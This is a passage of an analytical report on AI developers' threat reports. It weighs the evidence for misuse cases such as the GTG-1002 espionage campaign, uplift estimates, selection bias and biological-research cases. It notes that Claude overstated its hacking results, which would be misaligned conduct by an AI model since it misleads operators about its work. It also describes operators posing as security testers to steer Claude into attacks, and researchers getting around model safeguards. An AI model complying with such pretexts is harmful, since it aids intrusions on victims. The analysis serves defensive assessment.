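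Anthropic's and Google's findings have changed over time, which probably reflects a real change in what attackers do, though neither company's reports can show how large that change is. Anthropic cites campaigns by a political hacker, several criminals and a state espionage operator as examples of work that once needed many skilled people, but these examples don't support its headline equally well. If the espionage operator belongs to Midnight Blizzard, it was sophisticated before it used AI. Its campaign can then show that a skilled group now needs fewer people, but not that unskilled people can run such a campaign.

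### Why companies publish

Anthropic says it has a responsibility to disclose misuse of its services, and hopes that other developers will recognise the same patterns on their own platforms. OpenAI wants its industry and wider society to get better at spotting and avoiding threats. These reasons are believable, since other companies do act on what they learn, but the developers also have other reasons to publish.

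The research and advisory firm Forrester describes the reports partly as marketing. Its *AI Vendor Threat Research And Cybersecurity's Cynicism Problem* argues that lack of trust keeps businesses from adopting AI, and that a threat report reassures them by showing that the developer noticed the abuse, stopped it and added protections. Publishing also suggests to policymakers that the industry can regulate itself, and it puts pressure on competitors to disclose as much. Forrester still criticises security professionals who dismiss the reports as hype, because only the companies that run the models can see this abuse. Forrester has its own interest in the reports, since it advises security managers to use them to argue for bigger budgets and sells those managers further advice.

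Anthropic's reports include more than the cases it stopped quickly, which suggests that marketing is not its only motive for publishing them. For example, Anthropic disclosed that the Russian group stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency, and described its own response.

Policy is another motive, most visible in OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026). In one of its two cases, accounts that probably came from China produced comments and cartoons blaming data centres for higher electricity bills. In the other, similar accounts attacked American tariffs and technology policy, and had links to a network that falsely claimed ChatGPT had leaked users' data. Most of the posts attracted little or no attention. OpenAI put the activity in the lowest category of the Breakout Scale, which measures how far a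 propaganda operation spreads beyond its own accounts.

OpenAI probably chose these cases for their subject rather than the harm they did. It needs data centres, and its report calls them a foundation of American technological leadership. OpenAI acknowledges that public worries about energy prices are real, but readers may still associate opposition to data centres with Chinese propaganda, which would suit the company. A year earlier, Nimmo and colleagues introduced their June 2025 report by referring to OpenAI's proposals for the US government's AI Action Plan. This is a reason not to treat the cases' prominence as a measure of the threat, though it doesn't make them false.

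Developers also publish cases in which they are the victims. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes people who tricked the company's models into revealing their internal reasoning, which could help someone build a competing model. Anthropic includes similar campaigns among its seven areas of harm. Both companies have a commercial interest in stopping this copying, whether or not it leads to crime or espionage.

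Google sells security services, and its threat reports appear beside an invitation to request a demonstration of its threat intelligence product. It can therefore benefit when readers worry about AI attacks in general, while OpenAI and Anthropic have more need to convince readers that their own models are well guarded.

### Why companies withhold

When a developer publishes a case, it also admits that someone misused its product. A developer that describes twenty cases can look more dangerous than a rival that describes none, even if the rival has not looked for misuse. Forrester notes that cybersecurity companies tend to reveal their own breaches only when forced to, and that customers often have to sign confidentiality agreements before they get details.

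Legal risk probably also affects what the companies publish, though they do not give it as a reason. A victim's lawyers could use a report to show what the developer knew about an attack. Anthropic does not name most of the Russian group's victims. OpenAI found nearly 100 articles that Iranian operators had placed under false names, but as Antoniuk notes, it did not name any of the publications that ran them. Leaving out names protects victims from embarrassment and further attacks, but makes the reports harder for outsiders to check.

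Companies also have good reason to keep their detection methods secret. The operators in OpenAI's data-centre case had studied how Facebook enforces its rules, and they planned backup accounts and separated their activity to avoid discovery. People that careful would presumably study threat reports too. Developers can safely publish some clues, such as an odd phrase on the fake institute's website that OpenAI traced to a literal translation from a Slavic language. They are less likely to publish clues that still help them find new accounts. An absence premise depends on how many similar operations detection would miss, which outsiders can't judge without knowing how detection works.

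Developers sometimes share more with other companies than with the public. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) is about another Cambodian network, which OpenAI began investigating after a lead from WhatsApp. OpenAI then shared further signs of the activity with industry partners and the authorities.

### Companies that publish nothing

Many AI companies do not publish this kind of information. The American Security Project's *The AI Threat Transparency Gap* reviewed thirty American and Chinese AI companies and found that 60 per cent of the American companies and none of the Chinese ones published detailed information about novel risks involving their products, services or customers. This category is wider than threat reports, so the share of American companies that regularly publish threat reports, as OpenAI does, could be well below 60 per cent.

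No Chinese company in the review publishes comparable reports, which limits what readers can learn from the American ones. OpenAI could not explain why the operators in its two June cases used American AI to attack American AI policy, especially since the Chinese law-enforcement effort it exposed in February favoured locally run Chinese models. If such operators switched entirely to Chinese services, OpenAI would find fewer of them even if they produced just as much propaganda, and there would be no Chinese reports to show where they had gone.

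## What a single case report establishes

A case in a threat report usually reads as one story, but it combines several claims that rest on different evidence. A reader can accept that hackers used Claude to attack thirty organisations and still doubt that they worked for China or needed Claude to succeed.

| Claim | Evidence a developer may have | Who else could check it |
|---|---|---|
| The operation happened | Users' requests, account records, signs of a break-in | Victims and the investigators they hire |
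| This actor did it | Network addresses, choice of targets, working hours | Intelligence agencies and security companies that track the same group |
| The model did these tasks | Prompts, responses, records of the tools the model used | Usually nobody, unless the developer shares its logs |
| The model made this much difference | Estimates of what people would have needed to do the same work | Nobody directly |
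| This harm followed | Stolen files that passed through the model, the attackers' own boasts | Victims and regulators |

### The GTG-1002 campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation the company detected in mid-September 2025. A group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002 and believes is sponsored by the Chinese state used Claude Code against roughly 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of break-ins.

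The operators had built software that split each attack into small jobs and passed them to copies of Claude. They told Claude that they worked for legitimate security companies and were testing defences. Claude mapped networks, found weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, collected passwords and sorted stolen data by its intelligence value. It mostly used open-source tools that security testers also use. A person chose the targets and approved the important steps, such as moving from looking for a flaw to exploiting it.

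Anthropic has good evidence that the operation happened, because it could read the requests and see what came back. It also notified affected organisations, which could compare its account with their own records. In December 2025 Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that studies dangerous capabilities, repeated the main points to Congress under oath. The hearing record, the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), is useful mainly because Graham gave details that the report had left out, but it isn't independent confirmation.

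The number of successes is less certain. Claude often overstated its findings, and sometimes claimed to have passwords that didn't work or presented public information as a discovery, so a count based only on its messages would be too high. Anthropic writes that its investigation validated the successful intrusions, but does not explain how. CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* also overstates the number. It opens by saying that Anthropic had reported breaches of at least 30 organisations, which counts every target as a breach.

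Anthropic has published little about the harm, and gives no total for the stolen data or estimate of what the theft cost the victims. Claude took login details, system settings and confidential business information, and Anthropic thinks the group passed its access to other teams for longer-term spying.

Anthropic attributes the campaign to China with high confidence. Graham cited the network the group used to hide its location, targets that matched known Chinese interests, and activity that followed a Chinese working day, including lunch breaks. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that the group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state hackers, and that he could not reveal all the evidence. The working hours are weak evidence, since several other countries share China's time zone and a careful group could fake its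 hours. The infrastructure is probably much better evidence, but outsiders can't examine it. MITRE is more cautious, and calls the link to China "likely" in ATT&CK, its catalogue of attack techniques.

Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found the choice of Claude odd. A Chinese state group could have used a private model, where no American company would be watching, so she suspected the hackers wanted people to notice them. Graham's simpler explanation was that they probably chose Claude because it was good at programming and at working on its own.

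### What "80 to 90 per cent" measures

The report's most quoted claim is that Claude carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the work. Anthropic derived this figure from the pace, volume and pattern of the requests. At the peak Claude made thousands of requests, often several per second, a rate no person could match. (Anthropic's shorter announcement, which has the same title, first gave the rate as thousands per second, and the company corrected it the next day.) That speed is strong evidence of automation, but it doesn't establish what share of the whole operation Claude performed.

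Claude's share of the work depends on what counts as work. The full report refers to "tactical" work, the announcement to the whole campaign, and Graham's oral testimony to work that previously required humans. In one of Anthropic's two examples with times, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and the operator spent two to ten minutes on review. In the other, Claude spent two to six hours extracting a database, and the operator spent five to twenty minutes. If the shortest times are paired with each other, and the longest with each other, the human share of the time was about 3 to 5 per cent. Counted by decisions, people had the larger share, because they made the four to six critical ones in each attack.

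None of these measures includes the work of building the framework. Klein said that people built it and that this was the hardest part of the whole system. The 80 to 90 per cent is therefore best read as Claude's share of the hands-on work once an attack was under way.

### Objections and Anthropic's reply

Many security researchers were unimpressed, mainly because Anthropic published no indicators of compromise. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, wrote that the report contained nothing defenders could act on, and that the techniques were all standard and detectable by existing products. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* (Murray, 2025) pointed out that other organisations could not find out whether the same group had attacked them. It contrasted Anthropic's report with a joint publication by American and foreign government agencies on Chinese espionage,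 which included detailed indicators.

Jen Easterly, a former director of the American cybersecurity agency CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but wanted to know which tasks AI had really accelerated and which ordinary tools could have done. She also asked for examples of prompts, code and failures. Others questioned the company's motives. According to The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*, Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, told a worried senator that he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture". LeCun worked for a competitor, and even a company that wants regulation can report an attack accurately.

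Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators with technology companies, research labs and others that had information-sharing agreements with it, and had chosen not to release them publicly. Graham later told Congress that the recipients included other leading AI developers. This partly answers Beaumont and Murray, since the recipients could search their own systems. The sharing does not help organisations outside those agreements, and the public still cannot tell whether anybody found a match.

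Publishing the indicators would have settled less than the argument suggested. A suspicious address in a victim's records can help confirm that an attack took place and may link it to a known group, but it looks the same whether a person or Claude directed the attack. The prompts and failures that Easterly requested would have tested the claim that made the case famous, that Claude directed the attack. SC Media listed other evidence that would increase confidence, including statements from victims and confirmation by a government agency, and noted that its absence did not make Anthropic's claims false.

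Later evidence has mostly come from Anthropic. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) gave GTG-1002 the maximum score of 100 on a scale of how concerning an actor's use of AI is, although its range of techniques was fairly ordinary. They also wrote that it had compromised critical infrastructure and government targets in several countries. The original report had mentioned government agencies and major technology companies among the confirmed victims, but not critical infrastructure, so the later account makes the harm look more serious. The score adds less, because it combines Anthropic's judgments of the actor's threat profile, the model's contribution and the observed or possible impact, and Guru and colleagues say that it does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

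Anthropic's September 2026 finding that other attackers now work in the same way is more helpful than a single case, because the logs of one strange operation would be easier to misread than those of many similar ones. The finding still comes from the same company, so confirmation by other firms would be stronger evidence.

### Google's AI-developed zero-day

Google had almost the opposite kind of evidence when it reported a zero-day exploit in May 2026. Google Threat Intelligence Group found that several prominent criminals were planning a mass attack with the exploit, which bypassed two-factor login on a popular open-source tool for managing computer systems. Google does not believe the criminals used Gemini, so it had no prompts or responses to read and had to infer AI's role from the code.

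The script contained many tutorial-style explanatory comments, neat textbook formatting, detailed help menus, and a made-up severity score that looked official. Google concluded with high confidence that a model had helped the criminals find the flaw and turn it into a usable attack.

These clues are good evidence that a model wrote at least part of the script, but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, because a person could have found it and then asked a model to write the code. Google cites the type of flaw as evidence that a model found it. A programmer had written an exception that contradicted the software's login rule. Traditional automated tools look for crashes and unsafe handling of data, so they tend to miss such errors, while language models are good at noticing when code contradicts its apparent purpose. This makes AI discovery plausible, but human reviewers find logical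 errors too.

The flaw is easier to confirm than anything in the GTG-1002 case. Google reported it to the software's maker, which could run the exploit and see whether it worked. The harm is much less certain, because the exploit needed a valid username and password, and Google thinks its own discovery may have prevented the attack.

### Observed and inferred use of AI

In *FragBench*, Mehta, Selvanayagam and colleagues (2026) collected 35 incident reports and coded each by how well the evidence supported the claim that AI was used. They wanted real cases on which to base a test of whether safeguards can recognise an attack that someone has split into innocent-looking requests.

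Mehta and colleagues considered the attacker's use of a language model directly observed in 18 of the 35 entries, meaning that either a company saw the use on its own platform or malware deployed in real attacks contained calls to a model. They considered it likely in four more, where a company had inferred it from other traces. Five entries had no label: two general statistics, an underground market for criminal chatbots, and two pieces of malware that nobody had seen in a real attack. The remaining eight, included as difficult test material, were hacks with no claimed AI involvement, such as the 2024 ransomware attack on the American company Change Healthcare. Citing the collection as 35 AI-enabled attacks would almost double the number with direct evidence.

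The final test uses 24 campaigns. AI use was directly observed in 13 of them, including GTG-1002. Google's zero-day came too late to be included, but it resembles an included phishing kit whose AI origin investigators inferred from its style.

Even "observed" covers different kinds of evidence. Mehta and colleagues worked from public information, so for GTG-1002, "observed" means that Anthropic reported seeing AI used. Malware that contacts a model while running is easier to verify, because any researcher with a sample can look for the calls. The coding also records only whether an attacker used AI, so an attacker who asked a chatbot to correct the spelling in one email could count as an observed case, even if the email would have worked as well uncorrected.

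### Why uplift is the weakest claim

Uplift depends on what the same people would have done without AI, which nobody can observe. Even complete access to the developer's logs would show only what Claude did, not whether the group would otherwise have hired more people, written ordinary scripts, used another model or given up.

For GTG-1002, Graham gave Congress Anthropic's "preliminary estimate" that Claude had done the work of a ten-person team managed by one operator, and supported it with the 80 to 90 per cent figure. The two numbers are consistent if people would otherwise have had to do by hand everything that Claude did, but Easterly objects that they might not have had to.

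An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose that a campaign takes 100 hours of work, of which Claude does 90 and people do 10. If people would otherwise have needed all 100 hours, Claude made them ten times as productive. Now suppose that ordinary scanning tools could have done half of Claude's share. Without Claude, people would have needed only 55 hours, so the gain is five and a half times. If they also spent 10 hours building the framework, their total with Claude rises to 20 hours and the gain falls to less than three times. Claude still did 90 per cent of the work during the attack. (Reusing the framework against thirty targets would spread its cost and bring the gain back up.)

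The success rate also doesn't show how much Claude helped the group, because we don't know how the group would have done without it. Murray suggests that Claude's fabrications may explain why the group got into only a few of its targets. If "a handful" means five, the group succeeded about one time in six. Without Claude, the same people might have had time for only five targets and broken into one of them, in which case Claude helped them a great deal. But they might also have broken into all five, and then Claude would not have increased the number of break-ins.

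Since then, Anthropic has examined uplift in terms of speed, scale and depth. These are easier to work with than one overall figure because they point to things an investigator can measure. For speed, Anthropic reports that one of the suspected ShinyHunters data thieves went from one stolen access token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. For scale, another collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. Depth is harder to define, but one example might be the work of the Russian espionage group GTG-20006, which spent several days taking apart a stolen drone vision system and recovered its design and parts list.

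These figures describe what happened with AI, so each still needs a baseline of what attackers could do without it. Three hours is fast, but some skilled intruders may have been that fast before. Ordinary scripts are good at copying tokens in bulk. The drone work seems most likely to show large uplift because it would normally need a specialist, although a state espionage service may employ one.

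An assessor could compare the three hours with records of earlier break-ins by similar criminals. This would be better than a guess, but the criminals and victims would be different, and defences have changed since then. The best evidence would come from a group that investigators had followed closely before and after it adopted AI. A developer can rarely provide this alone, because it usually first encounters a group when the group starts using its model.

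### What one case can do to a premise

An existence premise might not depend on uplift. One example is the premise that AI models cannot carry out most of the steps in a successful intrusion into a real organisation. The GTG-1002 case refutes this premise if the operation happened, Claude did most of the steps and at least one break-in worked. It doesn't matter whether the hackers were Chinese or whether ten people could have done the same without AI.

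Suppose an assessor is 95 per cent sure that the operation happened, 95 per cent sure that Claude did most of the steps if it happened, and 90 per cent sure that a break-in succeeded that way if both are true. The probability that all three are true is then about 81 per cent. A newspaper might want more certainty before calling the matter proved, but a developer making a safety argument has to show that its premises are sound, so it can't rely on one that is probably false.

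The same case is only weak evidence against premise A, that an attacker without professional skill cannot complete a multi-stage intrusion with AI help. Anthropic wrote that less experienced groups could now potentially carry out attacks like this one, but GTG-1002 was well funded and skilled enough to build its own framework. The stronger the evidence that a state was behind the campaign, the weaker the campaign is as evidence about amateurs. The case also does not refute a premise that AI has not produced new kinds of attack, since Graham said that the group used existing methods.

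A safety argument might assume that criminals have never used AI to discover an unknown flaw. Google's zero-day case refutes that assumption only if a model found the flaw. If a person found it and a model only wrote the script, the assumption could still be true.

A single case is much less useful against a frequency premise. Premise B says that few attackers are known to use models inside networks they have entered. GTG-1002 adds one to that number, but it gives no total from which to calculate a proportion. Even a complete count of such campaigns over a year would leave their rate very uncertain. If Anthropic caught every one and found exactly one, and such campaigns arise independently, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the underlying rate would run from about one every 40 years to between five and six a year.

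## How selection limits what can be inferred

A set of published cases is better evidence than a single case, but it is not a random sample. An operation has to pass several steps before it appears in a threat report, and some kinds of attackers pass them more easily than others.

### From operations to published cases

The number of cases a developer publishes equals the total number of operations multiplied by four shares: the share that use the developer's model, the share of those that the developer detects, the share of detected operations that it investigates in depth, and the share of investigated operations that it publishes. For example, if there were 1,000 operations and the shares were 0.5, 0.4, 0.25 and 0.2, the developer would publish 10 cases.

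| Step | Share that passes | Operations left | Over-represented afterwards | Under-represented afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker uses the developer's model | 0.5 | 500 | Criminals and small groups who want a strong commercial model | States and skilled groups with private models |
| Developer detects the operation | 0.4 | 200 | Careless, high-volume and returning users | Skilled users who split up their work or have a plausible cover |
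| Developer investigates in depth | 0.25 | 50 | Suspected state groups, work on dangerous subjects | Small-time criminals |
| Developer publishes the case | 0.2 | 10 | Novel or elaborate operations | Routine operations |

If the developer improves its detection from 40 to 80 per cent and nothing else changes, it publishes 20 cases instead of 10, although misuse has not increased. The count can also stay the same when misuse increases. If the developer has only enough analysts for 50 thorough investigations and the number of operations doubles to 2,000, it still investigates 50 and publishes 10.

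Estimating the total from the published cases is harder still, because it requires all four shares. If each share in the table could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, ten published cases would be compatible with anything from about 60 to 16,000 operations. Outsiders rarely have estimates that accurate. Martin (2026), in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*, notes that Anthropic's September report gives no broader figures for the misuse the company detects, so readers can't calculate what share of the detected misuse was published.

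The steps also affect which kinds of attackers appear in the reports. Careless attackers are more likely to be detected. One of the suspected ShinyHunters data thieves exposed the address of their own server and the access codes for several of their messaging bots, and mistakes like these make an operation easier to trace. Whether a detected case is investigated depends more on who the attacker seems to be. The blocked request about the mosquito-borne virus might never have led to an investigation without its link to a military institute. Anthropic removes many accounts from Chinese proxy networks through broad enforcement against account abuse, so these accounts often get less individual attention.

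Skill can make an operation either more or less likely to appear in a report. Suppose that, compared with unskilled operations, skilled ones are half as likely to use the developer's model and half as likely to be caught, but twice as likely to be fully investigated and four times as likely to be published. A skilled operation is then twice as likely to become a published case (½ × ½ × 2 × 4 = 2). If skilled operations were only an eighth as likely to be caught, they would be half as likely to become published cases. The published cases alone can't show which scenario is closer to the truth.

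### Evidence from ordinary cybersecurity

Security companies have published threat reports for much longer than AI developers have, and researchers have checked what those reports leave out. In *A tale of two cybers*, Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay collected 700 public reports on targeted attacks from 2009 to 2018, 629 from security companies and 71 from independent research centres. They expected the companies to favour attacks with an unusual technique, a prominent victim or a notorious attacker, because free reports partly advertise paid services. They also expected the companies to report few attacks on activists, journalists and charities, who seldom buy expensive security products.

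Only 82 of the 629 company reports (13 per cent) discussed an attack on civil society, and 22 made it their main subject. Eight tracked the use of commercial spyware against particular targets. When companies attributed attacks on civil society, they blamed China, Russia or Iran in 35 of 40 cases. The independent centres attributed more attacks to other governments, including Ethiopia's and Mexico's, than to those three.

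These figures alone don't prove a bias, because nobody knows what share of all attacks hits civil society. The true share could be about 13 per cent. The independent centres also choose their subjects. Deibert directs one of them, the Citizen Lab at the University of Toronto, which supplied the material for all three of the paper's case studies.

A comparison limited to one attacker is more convincing. The Russian group APT28, which Microsoft calls Forest Blizzard, appears in 57 of the company reports, and 15 of those mention civil society. The Citizen Lab examined a phishing campaign linked to the group and found that civil society made up 21 per cent of the targets and governments 24 per cent. In another APT28 campaign, the security company SecureWorks put civil society's share at 36 per cent. With that many activists and journalists among the targets, one would expect most reports on the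 group to mention them.

Some information seems to be lost when companies write up what they know. Maschmeyer and colleagues describe a report by the security company Trend Micro on a group that had also attacked Tibetan activists. The report's list of indicators of compromise included a domain named after Tibetan news, but its text described the group's interest in government, healthcare, transport and technology without mentioning Tibetans.

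In *A different cup of TI?*, Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues (2020) studied the reports that security companies sell, which are normally hard for researchers to access. Most vendors publish only a small fraction of these reports, as marketing. One of the team was an intern at an organisation that subscribed to two leading vendors, and so could analyse 7,308 paid reports and about 420,000 indicators of compromise from 2013 to 2018. Civil society was the third most common target in these reports, behind government and finance. This suggests that the companies often detect attacks on civil society but leave them out of what they publish, although the two vendors may differ from the companies in the other study.

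The paid reports also had large gaps. Both vendors claimed to track the same 22 groups, but on average only 2.8 per cent of the internet addresses listed for those groups appeared in both vendors' reports, as did 4.0 per cent of the domains and 2.5 per cent of the file fingerprints. The highest overlap in addresses for any group was 21 per cent. When both vendors listed the same indicator, one listed it about a month later than the other on average. Low overlap doesn't always mean that a vendor missed an operation, because an attacker can use a fresh server for each victim. But a customer of either vendor would have received only a small part of what was known about these groups.

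Not all of this applies to AI developers. Anthropic's September report has several cases of governments monitoring dissidents, including two linked Iranian units, one of which claimed to have profiled 6,388 people in a year. An AI developer can see the person building the surveillance tool, whether or not the victims can afford a security company. The preference for novelty does apply, and the focus on American adversaries probably does too. Anthropic's six cases of conventional weapons work come from China, Russia and Yemen. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China or Russia, so a weapons engineer there breaks its rules by using Claude at all, while the company has less reason to investigate one in an allied country.

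### Estimating unseen actors from two lists

If two developers kept full lists of the threat actors they had caught, researchers could in principle use the overlap to estimate how many both had missed. Ecologists estimate animal populations similarly, by marking and releasing one catch and then counting the marked animals in the next.

Suppose that one developer lists 40 actors, another lists 30, and 12 actors appear on both lists. The first developer has then caught 12 of the second developer's 30, or 40 per cent. If those 30 are typical of all actors, the first developer has caught 40 per cent of the total. Its 40 actors are 40 per cent of 100, so the estimated total is 100. In general,

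*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the lengths of the lists, *m* is the number of actors on both and *N* is the estimated total. The two developers know 58 different actors between them, which leaves 42 that neither has found.

The calculation depends on the two developers finding actors independently, but developers send each other tips. If tips raise the overlap from 12 to 24 while the lists stay the same length, the estimate falls to 40 × 30 / 24 = 50. Together the developers then know of 46 different actors, so only four seem to be missing, even though there may still be 100 in total.

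Bouwman and colleagues provide a real example of how far this can go wrong. They also collected free public lists of malicious internet addresses, deliberately including some whose entries other lists often reuse. Two of the lists had about 59,000 and 56,000 addresses and shared roughly 80 per cent of them. The formula gives a total of about 72,000, and the two lists together would already contain about 69,000 of those. But a third free list from the same month had about 122,000 addresses, more than the estimated total, and each of the other two contained only about 2 per cent of them.

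The formula can also overestimate the total. In the last five months of 2018, the two paid vendors had 44 indicators in common, 13 per cent of one vendor's list and 1.3 per cent of the other's. The formula gives about 26,000 indicators in total, seven times as many as the vendors had between them. This is probably too high if their customers are in different industries or countries, because each vendor would then see attacks that the other had little chance of seeing.

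Errors in both directions are likely when the total number of misusers is estimated from the overlap between AI developers' lists. Careless actors are easy for every company to catch, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. Actors who use only one company's model reduce the overlap and raise the estimate, as do actors whom the companies know by different names. People who only ever use private models will be missed however many commercial developers' lists are combined, because they have no chance of appearing on any of them. Published reports can't serve as these lists, because they contain the cases each company found interesting rather than everyone it caught.

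### What no published cases can mean

An absence premise relies on the lack of published cases, and the strength of that evidence depends on the selection chain. Let *p* be the probability that any one real case ends up in a published report. If there are *N* independent cases, the probability that none is published is (1 − *p*) raised to the power *N*. Statisticians often treat a value of *N* as compatible with the evidence, at the 95 per cent level, if it would produce the observed result at least 5 per cent of the time. When *p* is small, a lack of published cases is therefore compatible with any *N* below about 3/*p*.

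If *p* is 0.15, the limit is about 20 real cases (the exact calculation gives 18). In the invented chain at the start, an operation had a 1 per cent chance of being published, so finding no published cases would be compatible with up to about 300 real ones. These are upper limits, not estimates, because there would also be no published cases if there were no real ones.

The rule assumes that cases go unpublished for unrelated reasons. If twenty groups all use the same downloaded model, a single gap in monitoring hides all of them, so finding none can't be used to estimate how many there are.

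The value of *p* also depends on what the premise is about. An AI-assisted attack that cut off a city's electricity would become known even if the developer didn't report it, although people might not learn that AI was involved. A failed plan for the same attack might exist only in a conversation log. A lack of reports is therefore much better evidence that a visible disaster has not happened than that nobody is trying to cause one.

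### Biological misuse

Premise C, that no one is seriously using AI to work towards a biological weapon, is an absence premise about attempts. Before September 2026, the lack of published cases from developers gave it almost no support. Anthropic knew of no private company that had ever published evidence of possible misuse of its platform for this purpose. If companies don't publish such cases, *p* is close to zero however good their detection is.

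Anthropic then published five cases, all involving its own models. They include the mosquito-borne virus research, the two toxin projects, and work on bird flu and on the virus family that includes smallpox. None of them refutes C. Anthropic describes the people involved as working scientists and does not claim that they intended harm. It thinks the cases show that researchers linked to states of concern evade its controls to do work that could serve either medicine or weapons. It does not think they show that Claude is bringing a biological attack closer.

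Press coverage made some of this sound more definite. Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research* says that people used models to develop biological weapons in all five cases. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* is more accurate in calling the efforts "possible", but "blocked" is too strong for the toxin projects, which Claude mostly helped with. An assessor who relied on Engadget's description would wrongly conclude that C was false.

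Still, some cases meet most of the terms in C. The bird flu researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about how the virus adapts to mammals, and labels in the data suggested that the research group probably had physical samples. This was a sustained effort by capable people, but nobody has established that they were working towards a weapon. The same research could help scientists recognise a dangerous natural strain early.

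Claude contributed little in that case too. Anthropic's classifiers kept the work on its weakest models, which mostly provided clerical help with data analysis and study design. In the smallpox-family case, the much stronger Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application in about an hour, but the application focused on weakening a virus.

Purpose is the hardest part of C to determine from a developer's records. Anthropic's Jacob Klein told The New York Times that users don't announce a plan to kill everybody. Some users may not know what their work is for. Anthropic cites Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, where most of the thousands of researchers believed their work was basic or defensive science. If one of them had used Claude, even a complete record of the conversations might have looked innocent.

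The difficulty of establishing a project's purpose lowers *p* a good deal. Suppose a developer would find, investigate and be willing to publish 15 per cent of real weapons projects, but could establish the purpose of only one in five of those. The chance that a real project leads to a published case refuting C is then 3 per cent, and the number of real projects compatible with no such case being published rises from 20 to 100.

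The researchers' attempts to hide are also weak evidence of their purpose. Anthropic blocks whole countries, so any scientist in one of them, including one who works on vaccines, has to disguise their location to use Claude. The block can't explain why one toxin researcher asked Claude to keep the identity of the proteins vague in official progress reports, but ordinary scientific or state secrecy might.

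Anthropic's 30-day search for research linked to adversarial state institutions is more useful than an absence of reports, because its scope is known. Anthropic describes some of the roughly 35 efforts it found as having notable dual-use potential, but doesn't identify any as a weapons project. This counts in favour of C for those institutions in that month, though the same difficulty about purpose applies.

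There are also reasons outside the threat reports to doubt C. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* cites the American intelligence agencies' 2026 threat assessment, which says that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. That does not show that any of these programmes makes serious use of AI. But somebody who put the chance that at least one does at 50 per cent, and thought that a real case had a 5 per cent chance of becoming public, should lower the first figure only to about 49 per cent after hearing of none. C may still be true, but relying on it requires better grounds than the lack of a published case.

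### The absence of cases on the strongest models

Only one of the misuse cases in Anthropic's September report involved its most capable models, Fable and Mythos. In that case, the Chinese company Zhipu tried to copy Fable's hacking abilities and gave up. In the part of the report on hacking, Anthropic also writes that "no malicious activity was found" on either model. This could mean that Anthropic searched all their traffic and found nothing, or only that the operations it investigated had used other models, which would be much weaker evidence.

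Restricted access is enough to explain the lack of misuse cases involving Mythos. Before June 2026 only about 200 organisations could use it, according to SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public*. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* shows that the company still limits the latest version to vetted organisations. A criminal would have to work for one of these organisations or steal its access, so the lack of cases is weak evidence of how many criminals would like to use Mythos or what they could do with it.

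Fable was publicly available for only about nine weeks of the nine months that Anthropic's misuse report covers. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company released the model on 9 June, took it offline on 12 June because of American export controls, and restored it on 1 July. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), Fable 5.1 came out on 1 September, which was too late to count. Anthropic published the misuse report on 10 September, so it had little time to finish investigating anything that began in August.

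A calculation with invented numbers shows how much the short exposure matters. Suppose that a report contains 30 cases spread evenly over 39 weeks, and that Fable handled 10 per cent of all traffic during its nine weeks. If attackers used Fable in proportion to its traffic, the expected number of Fable cases would be 30 × 9/39 × 0.1, or about 0.7. The chance of seeing none would be 50 per cent even if Fable's safeguards did nothing. Perfect safeguards would make that chance 100 per cent, so the absence of cases favours perfect safeguards over useless ones by only two to one. If Fable had handled half of all traffic, the expected number would be about 3.5, the chance of seeing none would fall to 3 per cent, and the absence would be strong evidence that something was keeping attackers away. Anthropic has not disclosed Fable's real share of traffic. From 8 July most subscribers had to pay for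 Fable separately, which probably reduced it.

Zhipu's move from Fable to less protected models is some direct evidence that the safeguards worked. But one company's switch doesn't show how often other attackers gave up, and Zhipu wanted large numbers of answers, which are easier to notice than a hacker's occasional question. Fable launched with almost all biology questions blocked, which alone could explain why no biological case involved it.

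The safeguards can also change which model a case is recorded under. When Fable's classifiers stop a request, the system may send it to the weaker Opus 4.8. A hacker who started with Fable but got all their useful answers from Opus might therefore be recorded as an Opus case. The absence of Fable cases would then be good evidence that attackers had not obtained Fable's full abilities, but not that they hadn't tried to use it.

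It is harder to judge whether misuse went undetected. The 30-day retention rule gave Anthropic better records for Fable than for many uses of its other models, which should have helped it detect misuse. But the classifiers that block dangerous requests also help Anthropic notice them, so an attacker who fools the classifiers may avoid both blocking and detection. Anthropic acknowledges that classifiers sometimes miss dangerous content. In June, researchers at Amazon got around Fable's safeguards and had the model identify software flaws, in one case with code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic found that many weaker models could do the same. This suggests another reason for the lack of cases, since attackers had little to gain from getting around Fable's safeguards if a weaker model was good enough.

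Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that nobody had yet told the company of a worrying bypass that led to a harmful result. The statement came three days after Fable 5's release, and the people most likely to use a bypass for harm are the least likely to report it.

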